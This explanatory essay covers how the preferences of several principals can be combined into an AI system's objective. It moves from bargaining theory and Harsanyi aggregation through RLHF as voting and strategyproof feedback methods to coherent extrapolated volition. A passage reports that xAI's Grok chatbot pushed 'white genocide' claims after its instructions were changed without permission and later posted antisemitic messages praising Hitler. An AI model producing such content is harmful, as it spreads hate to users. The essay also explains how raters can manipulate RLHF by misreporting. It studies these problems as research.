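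Critch argues that game theory and bargaining theory lack the idea of a boundary, which he describes as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. This matters here because the owners are dividing up something inside Cal, and a model that lists only Ann's and Ben's utilities would be the same if they were dividing a cake.

One solution is to make Cal a third party. Suppose Cal currently shares Ben's taste for quality, so both of them get 1 − s, and nobody gets anything without a deal. Under a three-person Nash rule, they maximise s(1 − s)(1 − s), which gives Ann a share of one-third instead of one-half. If Cal could get 0.4 by quitting, her share would fall to about 0.24. Being included in the bargain is thus worth more to an adult who can find another job than to a child who can't leave home or a machine that can't leave at all.

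This arrangement would also give the owners a new reason to influence Cal early. If Ann made Cal thrifty before the talks began, Cal would vote with her and her share would be two-thirds. Giving Cal a veto would create the same problem, since it would protect whatever Cal wants when the veto takes effect.

If Cal is a machine, a copy saved before either owner had any influence could bargain on Cal's behalf, although the developer would have shaped that copy too. If Cal is human, the owners could at least agree not to lobby Cal until Cal had stated some terms. Neither approach would help a young child with few settled preferences. An adult would have to represent the child, and the parents might then fight over which adult to choose.

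## How is an AI system's objective set when several people can influence it?

Once Ann and Ben have agreed how much say each will have over a machine like Cal, somebody still has to turn their agreement into an objective. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. If Ann alone operates Cal and it always buys the cheapest option, as she wants, Cal is directly aligned even though Ben dislikes every purchase.

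Social alignment requires some way of combining what different people want. The best-known argument for a particular way comes from the economist John Harsanyi.

### Adding up utilities

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three conditions hold:

- Each member's preferences obey the standard axioms for choices between gambles, so the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
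- The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

To see why, suppose Cal ranks prospects on the owners' behalf. If two prospects give Ann the same expected utility and also give Ben the same expected utility, both owners are indifferent, so Cal must be too. Cal's utility therefore depends only on the pair of numbers (a, b) that a prospect gives Ann and Ben. A coin toss between two prospects gives each owner the average of what the two prospects would give them, and it must give Cal the average of Cal's two utilities as well. Only a linear formula always turns averages into averages like this. If we set Cal's utility to zero when both owners get zero, it must equal

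v × a + w × b

for some fixed weights v and w. If Cal must also side with either owner whenever the other is indifferent, both weights are positive.

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights, and small differences between them can greatly change the outcome. Suppose Ann's weight is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.49. Each of the ten purchases adds 0.51 to Cal's utility if it matches Ann's preference and 0.49 if it matches Ben's, so Cal makes all ten as Ann prefers. The Nash bargaining solution would split them evenly if the owners had equal fallbacks. With equal weights, Cal is indifferent between all ways of dividing the purchases, including giving them all to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin between two people seems fairer than favouring one of them, but an equally weighted sum is the same in both cases.

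The weights also mean little unless the owners' utilities are measured on a common scale, and each owner's utility has its own scale. Doubling all of Ben's utility values would not affect a Nash bargain, but here it would double his influence on Cal.

Harsanyi argued for giving each person's utility equal weight. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, he imagined a risk-neutral person who didn't know whose life she would have and thought each equally likely, so she would want the average utility to be as high as possible. But she could calculate that average only if she could already compare different people's utilities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can do this without some further moral judgement.

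### When the principals disagree about facts

Harsanyi's formula also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Critch worked out what happens when they don't, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. A robot will divide the cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from all of it, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

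If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the color. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow that plan. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always halves the cake, and if her share is above two-thirds, it always gives her the whole cake.

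An efficient plan must instead shift weight towards whoever predicted better. Suppose Ann and Ben start with weights of 0.5 each. Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an office block will open next door this year, and Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. The block opens. Cal multiplies each owner's weight by the probability they gave this event, so Ann gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Cal then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives Ann 0.9 and Ben 0.1.

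The reason is that each owner judges a plan in advance by their own beliefs. In calculating expected utility, Ann counts whatever Cal would do for her if the block opened at 90 per cent of its value, while Ben counts whatever Cal would do for him in that event at only 10 per cent. Ben therefore expects to lose little by letting Ann have her way if the block opens, and to gain a lot if she lets him have his way when it doesn't. Under the best plan, all ten purchases go to whoever was right, and each owner expects nine instead of five.

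Once the block has opened, Ben gets nothing and would like to end the arrangement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a deal works only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after the bet is settled. If the loser could always walk away and still get two purchases their way, Cal would have to give the loser at least two. Each owner would then expect 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, still better than five. If the loser could walk away with five, there would be nothing left to bet. The arrangement therefore suits owners who can commit to it or who have poor alternatives.

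Ben might also object on principle. Ann gains influence over what Cal pursues because she was right about an office block, which is no evidence that thrift is a better aim than quality. After three predictions like this one, Ben's weight would be about 0.001. He did agree to this, but he expected to win, as anyone who makes a bad bet does. The owners would also have less to bet on if hearing each other's views brought their predictions closer together. Critch and Russell assume that each owner knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change their own mind.

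### Training from feedback as a vote

Developers often set a chatbot's objective through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask many people to compare pairs of the chatbot's answers, train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. They rarely write down a formula for combining people's utilities.

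RLHF works much like a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that it is equivalent to the Borda count, which gives a voter's last choice no points, the next-to-last one point, and so on. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If every pair is equally likely to come up, B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent. The chatbot therefore learns to give answer B, even though most raters rank A first.

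Two of the three raters who like A best can change this by pretending to think that B is the worst answer.

| Points under the Borda count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five raters are honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Two raters pretend that B is worst | 6 | 5 | 4 |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that raters become strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers. Most raters probably know little about this and have no stake in the result, but a campaign group that organised volunteers to rate a chatbot's answers on abortion would have a stake and a reason to learn how the answers are combined.

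The comparison with voting has limits, because raters often aren't stating what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask them whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. A rater who applies those standards is more like a judge than a voter, and whoever writes the standards may have more influence than any rater. Counting everyone's judgement equally can also do harm. If most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, the chatbot may learn that it is acceptable.

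### Exaggeration and the median

A simple change of rule sometimes removes the incentive to misreport. Suppose three raters are deciding how readily a chatbot should answer medical questions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Their ideal points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and each rater prefers results closer to their own ideal.

| Rule | Everyone is honest | The last rater reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
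| Mean | 0.533 | 0.567 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the result is the mean of the reports, the last rater can move it closer to 0.9 by exaggerating. The first rater can respond by reporting 0, which brings the mean back to 0.5. Neither of them can then get a better result by changing their report, and the middle rater already has the result she wants. The exaggerations cancel out in this case, but the developers now wrongly believe that two of the raters hold extreme views.

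Under the median, the last rater gains nothing from reporting 1. Only a report below 0.5 would change the result, and it would move the result away from that rater's ideal point. The drawback is that the median does not depend on how far away the other raters are, so the result would be the same if the last rater's ideal point were 0.51 instead of 0.9.

Taking the median works because all the options lie on one line and each person's preferences have a single peak. Among any three options on such a line, the middle one is never anybody's worst. But if raters rank three answers to a question about a war, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB, each answer is somebody's worst, so the median won't work however the answers are arranged on a line.

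The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no replacement for the median will work in general. If people may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and the rule doesn't use chance, then the only rule that never rewards a lie is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. Lying may still be rare or difficult, because a rater has to know roughly what the others will say before she can tell which lie would help her.

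### Feedback methods that resist misreporting

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for training AI systems on feedback from people with different preferences reward people for misreporting those preferences. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

One of their examples fits the café. Ann cares only about thrift and Ben only about quality. A balanced plan scores 0.5 on each, and a cheap plan scores 0.75 on thrift and 0 on quality. If both owners are honest, the balanced plan has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. But suppose Ann claims to hate quality as much as she loves thrift. The balanced plan is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to her by her own report, so its total falls to 0.5 and the cheap plan wins with 0.75. Ann's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from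 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. A strategyproof method prevents this by ensuring that no rater gains from misreporting their preferences. But they also show that, with k raters, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 20 per cent with five raters. The proof treats the choice of a system's behaviour as an election. By a version of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. In the first case the other raters may get nothing, and in the second both options may be useless to everyone.

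The paper's own method gives up a little protection against lying to avoid this loss. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses the behaviour that does best on a pessimistic reading of the data. A rater can still gain by lying, but the most she can gain shrinks as the data grow, roughly halving when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. If there are also many raters and they cover the possibilities well, the system's behaviour approaches the best possible.

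The guarantee depends on being able to set every feature independently of the others. In the café, this would require a plan that scored as high as possible on both thrift and quality. Ann would then have no reason to pretend to hate quality, because more quality would not mean less thrift. The method is therefore more secure when raters disagree about which features are good than when they must give up some of one feature to get more of another, as Ann and Ben must.

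*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) explains that under any strategyproof method, each person in effect faces a menu that depends only on what the others report, and gets their favourite item on it. With the median, for example, if the other reports are 0.2 and 0.5, the last rater can bring about any result from 0.2 to 0.5. Her favourite in that range is 0.5, which she gets by reporting honestly.

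They prove that two familiar procedures are strategyproof when a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One takes a separate vote on each choice the system will face, counting which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. Ann's trick fails under this rule because claiming to hate quality doesn't give her vote more weight. But Ben's vote also gets no extra weight when a choice matters far more to him than to her.

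The other is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce its average effects without a lottery. But random dictatorship can miss good compromises. In Cal's choice of a coffee supplier, each owner would have an even chance of getting 4 or 0, for an average of 2, while the mid-priced supplier would give both owners 3.

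Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, take a different approach that resembles Critch's shifting weights. They consider workers who report facts, such as whether a road is congested, and who may exaggerate to gain influence or pay. After each round, the platform checks the reports against road sensors and gives more weight to workers who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that each worker then does best by reporting honestly. The platform's total extra loss, compared with trusting the most accurate worker from the start, only doubles when the number of rounds quadruples. Taking the median report does much worse here because it never gives the most accurate worker full weight.

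This works because there is a fact about whether a road is congested. No sensor can measure whether Cal should care more about thrift or quality, so the method cannot settle disputes over what a system's objective should be. It might still help when raters disagree partly because some of them have the facts wrong.

Reporting preferences honestly doesn't guarantee equal influence. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly select from a system's output over the long run. Neither can gain by misreporting, and each party's influence comes from how the process unfolds. The paper also finds a conflict between fairness, equal influence and coverage of both parties' preferences.

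### Where influence enters

Raters influence only one part of developing an AI system. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask what the people affected could decide together at each stage of the process, which they call collective control. The last column of the table below is a rough guide to what each decision mostly changes.

| Stage | What people could decide together | What it mostly changes |
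|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to build the system at all, and which tests it must pass | What anyone may use it for |
| Data | Which kinds of material to include or leave out | What it knows and tends to favour |
| Labelling | Which labels to use and how to settle disagreements | What it treats as good or bad |
| Architecture | How to balance ability against energy use or ease of explanation | What it can do |
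| Training objectives | How to balance accuracy, safety, fairness and cost | What it pursues |
| Fine-tuning | Which values to train into it | What it pursues |
| Deployment | Whether it has passed the tests | Whether anyone may use it |
| Runtime | Which sources it consults and which principles it follows | How it behaves from day to day |

Bachmann and colleagues observe that a small number of people at the developer now make most of these choices. They suggest a voting method for each stage. For numerical thresholds, such as how much bias to tolerate in a system that screens job applicants, they suggest taking the median vote, which limits the effect of extreme and strategic votes. To choose a written list of principles to train into a model, they suggest methods for electing a committee, with the principles as the candidates. Architecture is harder for the public to control, because developers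 can always say that a technical requirement rules out what people want.

They also propose testing a finished system by treating it as a voting rule that takes a question and everyone's stated preferences and returns an answer. In their example, a chatbot advises school pupils on what to study, and universities, parents and education authorities each say what they would like it to mention. A tester can compare the chatbot's answers with and without this input. If everyone prefers the answers given without it, something has gone wrong. A tester can also check whether a university ever does worse by stating its preferences than by staying silent, or whether the chatbot keeps leaving out small universities that offer suitable courses.

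Bachmann and colleagues leave open who counts as affected and how much weight each group deserves, which is Harsanyi's problem again. They want people to set the weights democratically, with expert advice. That would be better than letting the developer choose, but somebody must first decide who gets to vote.

Control over one stage may also have little effect without control over the others. Even if a thousand people voted on the values to train into a chatbot, one employee could still change its behaviour by adding a sentence to the instructions it reads before every conversation.

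### Disputes over deployed models

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions from then on.

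In July, xAI's published instructions for Grok included a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler, and xAI removed the line. The company later blamed an update that had restored some older instructions, and said the underlying language model was not at fault.

If xAI's account is right, nobody had retrained Grok. The instructions still affected which answers it tended to give, as well as limiting how people could use it. They were closer to an employer's orders than to a change of taste, because their effect would end when someone deleted them. Instructions can therefore influence a system quickly and with little effort, and their influence is easy to reverse. Publishing them helps outsiders see who is trying to influence the system and how, but doesn't give outsiders a say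 in what the instructions are.

The US government has tried to influence models through its choice of which ones to buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet part of this requirement by disclosing a model's instructions or other design documents.

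Formally, the order only sets terms for government purchases, so a developer that dislikes them can keep its model as it is and sell it to someone else. But the terms concern the model's values, which gives developers a reason to change those values. If a separate version for the government costs too much, the change may reach everyone who uses the model. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Many people would dispute that, so the order's definition of neutrality already favours one side.

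Restricting how a model is used is different from trying to change what it favours. A developer restricts use when it forbids customers to use its model for stalking, as does a government agency when it forbids its staff to put secret documents into a chatbot. Ann would be doing the same if she told Ben not to send Cal on personal errands. Such rules can also cause bitter disputes, but each side can in principle leave and use its own system, unlike rivals over the values of a model they share.

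### The case against adding up preferences

The voting rules and weighted sums described so far all start from people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards that the people affected could negotiate and agree on. These standards would depend on the system's job. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. They call this view contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that bases right and wrong on what people could agree to.

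One objection Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise to aggregation is that many small gains can outweigh a serious wrong. They discuss users who would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. Suppose each of 100 users would gain 1 from stories that copy a certain writer, and she would lose 50. The total favours copying, by 100 to 50. The contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the arrangement. The writer could, since she would lose far more than any single user would gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

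They also object on political grounds. A system that impartially served everyone's total utility would suit no developer that has investors to satisfy and national laws to obey. Whoever controlled it would have immense power, and might well use that power to impose their own values. Self-interested parties can more easily accept standards that leave each of them better off.

Defenders of aggregation can reply that the number of people affected should sometimes matter. If each of the 100 users stood to lose 49 from a ban on copying, it would be strange to impose the ban to protect one writer from a loss of 50. They can also cite Harsanyi's result that if a system's choices obey the axioms for gambles and respect unanimous preferences, they fit some set of weights on people's preferences, whether or not anyone chose those weights. So, they can argue, a negotiated standard that satisfies both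 conditions still implies weights but doesn't state them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that a rational system need not obey those axioms and, in particular, may treat some options as impossible to compare.

People may also be unable to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three answers. A system could follow standards that people would agree to, even if they haven't done so. People who disagree could often run separate systems, as long as those systems do little harm to others. People can also agree more easily on a few standards than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

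The last answer is the most convincing. Ann and Ben could probably agree that Cal should never buy spoiled milk or lie to either of them, even though they will never agree on how much good coffee is worth. Separate systems, like separate assistants, can get in each other's way. Relying on hypothetical agreement gives influence over the system to whoever works out what people would agree to. The same is true of proposals to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

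The two approaches can be combined. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise a weighted sum while limiting how much any person or group may lose. In the copyright example, a limit of 10 on anyone's loss would protect the writer whether or not the users' gains add up to more than 50. Ann and Ben could negotiate a few limits that neither could reasonably reject, and let Cal use a weighted sum for the remaining purchases. They would still have to agree on the weights, but the weights would matter less.

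## Should a person have to consent to what others, or an AI system, want for them?

If Cal maximises a weighted sum of what Ann and Ben want, the sum includes what they want for each other. Ann may want Ben to give up smoking, and Ben may want Ann to lose an argument with the landlord. Nobody needs permission to have such wishes, and they rarely hurt anyone by themselves, but they matter more if a government or a powerful AI system acts on them. Some philosophers and economists would therefore exclude certain preferences about others from the sum, and one proposal for AI would give the person concerned a say in whether to include them.

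### Personal and external preferences

Utilitarians judge a policy by the total satisfaction it brings, which can justify harming a minority to satisfy a prejudiced majority. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, by the law professor Howard Chang, discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority dislikes the mere presence of a small minority. Suppose that expelling the minority would lower each of its members' satisfaction by 1,000 units and raise each majority member's by 1. Expulsion would then increase total satisfaction if the majority were more than 1,000 times as large as the minority. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases were too fantastic to test a moral theory. But a large enough majority can outweigh any given harm, even if each member's prejudice is mild. In ordinary politics, a dislike of foreigners could tip a close decision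 about immigration.

In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting only personal preferences, which concern what people get themselves, and ignoring external preferences, which concern what others get. A white applicant's wish that a law school exclude black applicants would be personal if he wanted less competition and external if he despised them. Only the personal preference would count, and it would be weighed against the black applicants' own wish to study law.

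Dworkin called including external preferences a form of double counting. Suppose Ann wants music in the café and Ben wants silence just as much. Their neighbour Dee never comes in, but she dislikes Ben and hopes he loses. If her wish counts as much as theirs, Ben loses two to one because Dee dislikes him. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected in 1979 that ignoring a wish like Dee's was undercounting, since she then has no influence at all. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

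His underlying argument is that utilitarianism rests on giving everyone's preferences equal weight. A Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less, so a utilitarian who helps satisfy that wish is helping a theory that contradicts utilitarianism. Chang thinks "contradiction" is too strong a word, because someone can believe that a political view is false and still count the wishes of people who hold it. But even if that position is consistent, it is at least awkward, because such a utilitarian would sometimes make people's own lives worse to satisfy a view that she wants everybody to abandon.

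Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, wanted to leave out any that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, our moral duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He still counted the sadist as a member of the moral community, but gave no weight to the sadist's hostile preferences.

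The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering before the count "laundering preferences." He thought the decision to count preferences could itself provide reasons to filter them. If we add up people's wishes because we respect everyone equally, that respect also gives us a reason not to count a wish that some people be treated as inferior.

### When a filter removes too much

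Dworkin's filter also excludes benevolent preferences. A grandmother's wish for her grandson to recover from an illness is an external preference, just like a bigot's wish for his neighbour to fall ill. Dworkin excluded benevolence because it is rarely impartial. For example, a man who wishes everyone well may still slightly favour people of his own race.

For example, suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two sick children. The first has no family and would lose 15 units of well-being without the medicine. The second would lose 10, and her ten relatives would each lose 1 from grief. If the relatives' feelings count, the second child gets the medicine, by 20 to 15, and the first goes without because she has no family to grieve for her. But the relatives' grief would be real, and ignoring it seems harsh. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for family and friends, but later accepted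 Dworkin's view.

Dworkin would even exclude some preferences about a person's own life, if they depend on preferences about others. For example, someone may live frugally so that others can have more, or enjoy recycling because she cares about the environment. The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell describe an opera singer who would not perform for the fee alone, but performs because she loves to please an audience. If her pleasure doesn't count, the sum implies that she should stay at home. Chang would count such preferences and exclude only wishes about how other people live. She would count a man's moral wish to avoid seeing pornography in the street, but not his wish that his neighbours not look at it in private.

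Kaplow and Shavell's main objection is that any measure of welfare that uses information other than people's utilities will sometimes violate the Pareto principle by favouring a policy that makes everyone worse off. For example, suppose Lewd and Prude have one copy of the book, and reading it is worth 1 to Lewd and −1 to Prude. Prude also loses 2 if Lewd reads it, and Lewd gains 3 if Prude does.

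| State | Total of personal preferences | Prude's full utility | Lewd's full utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude reads | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Lewd reads | 1 | −2 | 1 |

If only personal preferences count, the best state is the one in which Lewd reads. But both men would rather Prude did.

Chang answers that a theory can contain several principles and give the Pareto principle priority. The filter would then apply only when people disagree. If both men want Prude to read the book, he reads it, but a majority can't use its prejudices to outvote a minority that objects. This avoids making everyone worse off, although it breaks some of the conditions that social choice theorists usually impose on a measure of welfare. It also relies on unanimity, which is nearly impossible to find among billions of people.

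### Coherent extrapolated volition

Harsanyi wanted to correct preferences as well as filter them. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the right state of mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard as the objective for a very advanced AI system.

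Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew what you know. A system that followed humanity's CEV would do this for everyone alive. It would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, and it would act where most of them would want the same thing. It would protect people's lives, since nearly everyone would presumably still want to stay alive, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would probably still disagree about them.

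CEV was partly meant to prevent a fight over who sets the goal. Rivals who disagree about what is right might agree to let a system work out what everyone would want on reflection, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to let an experiment decide. But as one reader pointed out in the discussion of Arbital's page, many people care about what happens in the world as well as about their own lives. Those preferences would conflict even if everyone could live in comfort.

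A parliament is one way to handle such conflicts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote. Yudkowsky adapted this for CEV by giving each person a delegate. Delegates can trade, so a minority that cares strongly about animals could give way on other matters in return for animal protections.

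The delegates bargain as if the system will draw one vote at random and follow it, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This imagined lottery is the disagreement point, and it is meant to stop a majority from ignoring everyone else. Suppose 51 per cent of people would be slightly pleased to see the other 49 per cent suffer. If the majority were certain to win the vote, it would have no reason to hold back. But if the minority has a 49 per cent chance of deciding everything, the majority will gladly give up this small pleasure in return for having its own concerns respected.

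### Bargaining with people who want harm

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), the AI researcher Thomas Cederborg showed that the lottery gives extra power to people who want others to suffer. In a hypothetical case, 1 per cent of humanity are fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment a superintelligent system can devise.

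Suppose that this punishment is worth −1,000 to each heretic and that the heretics' own favourite outcome is worth 0. A 1 per cent chance of the punishment is then worth −10 to each of them, so they would do better to vote for a certain but milder punishment worth −9, if the fanatics will vote for it too. The fanatics will agree if, say, the worst punishment is worth 100 to them and the milder one 10, since a 1 per cent chance of 100 is worth only 1. Almost everybody then votes for the milder punishment, and it wins.

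A less harmful minority of the same size would get far less. If another 1 per cent wanted to plant tulips on every football pitch, and this would leave everyone else worse off by 5, they could demand at most 0.05 per person to give up their chance of doing so. The fanatics can demand up to 10 because what they want is so much worse. Unlike Ann's threat to confuse Cal, theirs isn't a bluff, because they want the punishment and would vote for it if nobody made them an offer.

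The fanatics may also divide their victims against each other. In another of Cederborg's examples, they agree to spare heretics who are willing to convert if those heretics vote to punish the rest. Someone who wanted to punish everybody might instead accept a bribe, such as more than his share of influence over distant galaxies. The more harm he wished on others, the larger the bribe he could get.

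One critic replied that people's utilities are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for them. If the limit is −100, a 1 per cent chance of the worst outcome lowers the heretics' expected utility by only 1, so they would give up at most 1 unit of utility to avoid it. They would never accept a "milder" punishment that was still horrific, because it would also be close to the limit. The critic compared the fanatics' demand to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else.

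Cederborg answered that a chance of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 1,000, is not tiny. He accepted that the deal would fall through if the milder punishment were nearly as bad as the worst. But he expected that a system using all its ingenuity to hurt someone would find something far worse than its victim could imagine. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a bounded utility could level off however ingenious the torments became.

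A bound helps only if it is low compared with the value of the best outcome. Suppose 99 per cent of people agree on the best outcome, which is worth 1 to each of them, and an empty future is worth 0.

| Value of the worst outcome | Value of the lottery to each of the 99 per cent | Most that each would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| −100 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
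| −1,000 | −9.01 | 10.01 |

The fanatics get very little if the worst outcome is as bad as the best is good, but if it is 100 times as bad, the others would give up everything good about the future to avoid the lottery.

In a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky used the same ratio and agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from the lottery. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought it probably unwise for people of ordinary human intelligence to try.

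### Other ways to combine everyone's preferences

Simply removing the lottery would bring back the original problem, in which a 51 per cent majority could do whatever it liked to the rest. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg also rejects a rule that delegates may vote only for changes that leave nobody worse off. He argues that, among billions of people, anything the system did, including nothing, would make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options left.

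That is very plausible if every preference counts, because each fanatic is then worse off whenever a heretic goes unpunished. The rule would in effect let the fanatics veto mercy. If their wish to punish didn't count, it could no longer block anything, though ordinary conflicts over land and money still might.

A sum of utilities has a different weakness. To stop people from gaining influence by having larger numbers, a designer might rescale everyone's utilities to have the same standard deviation across all the options. Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who wants one outcome and considers all others equally worthless. If there are 10,000 options, an ordinary person might give half of them 1 and half of them 0, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. Bob gives one option 1 and the rest 0, which is a standard deviation of about 0.01. Rescaling both to a standard deviation of 1 multiplies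 the ordinary person's numbers by 2 and Bob's by 100, so Bob can outvote about 50 people who all want something else. He could outvote more people if there were more options, and a superintelligent system would have an enormous number of options. Bob's advantage comes from how narrow his wishes are, not from malice, but he could use it to hurt people if he wanted to.

Cederborg blames all these failures on the idea of a "Group AI", a system that does what a group wants. Such a system would adopt preferences about each person, such as where she should live or whether she should suffer, but she would have almost no influence over which ones because billions of others would outweigh her. He concludes that she should oppose any such system. His examples show that the danger exists, but not how likely it is. If most people wished each other well, a majority would be less likely to vote to hurt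 anyone. The lottery is especially dangerous because it works against people even when nearly everyone means well.

### A rule about preferences that concern you

Cederborg proposes that a system should take account of a preference about a person only if it is concern for her well-being, or if she would approve of the system doing so. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics meets neither condition, so the heretics no longer face a 1 per cent chance of −1,000 and have no reason to concede 9. He regards this kind of influence as necessary but not sufficient for a safe objective.

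Unlike Dworkin's rule, this one counts benevolent preferences about other people. It would count Ann's wish that Ben give up smoking if she were worried about his lungs, even if Ben told her to mind her own business. That is more paternalistic than John Stuart Mill's view that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce him. An inquisitor may also sincerely believe that pain will save a heretic's soul. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of "well-being", which would presumably exclude torture. But somebody has to write that reading into the system, and that person would gain some influence over everyone's life.

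The loophole would be smaller if a preference counted as concern only when it served the other person's interests as that person sees them. Harsanyi set a similar limit on paternalism, allowing it only if a person's own preferences remain the final test of what is good for him. Ann's wish that Ben quit smoking would then count if he would want to quit knowing the facts about smoking. The two conditions in the rule would be nearly the same, since Ben would usually approve of concern that served his own aims.

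Either version of the rule is hard to apply to children. A four-year-old who hates injections doesn't approve of his mother's wish that he have one, so her wish has to count as concern for him. But a devout mother and a secular father may each want their son to share their own outlook because they think he will live better that way. Both wishes then count as concern, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

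Asking what the boy would want if he knew more is no easier. Arbital would include very young children in CEV, partly because they will live in the future that the system shapes. But extrapolation starts from the values a person already has, and a small child has so few that he might grow into a man who was grateful for either upbringing. Adults face a milder form of the same difficulty, because anyone who could change what a person wants could also change what she approves of.

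Many preferences concern several people at once. A wish to abolish slavery is about slaves, who would approve, and slave owners, who would not. If everyone concerned had to approve, the owners could veto abolition. If a preference only had to show concern for somebody, fanatics could say they wanted to punish heretics to protect children from heresy. A consent rule might avoid both results by dividing the preference into parts. It would count the wish for slaves to go free and ignore any wish for their owners to suffer. But some preferences can't be divided this way. If Dee wants Ann to earn no more than Ben, her wish has no separate part about either of them.

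The rule also covers only people whose wishes the system consults, so it might not protect minds that the system creates later. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 per cent of humanity would, even on reflection, want to own artificial people as slaves. It suggests a safeguard in which the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project could veto the result. After a veto, the system would try again, leaving out any part of a person's wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the second result were also vetoed, the system would shut down. This filters preferences much as Harsanyi recommended, but it gives a veto to the people who already have the most influence.

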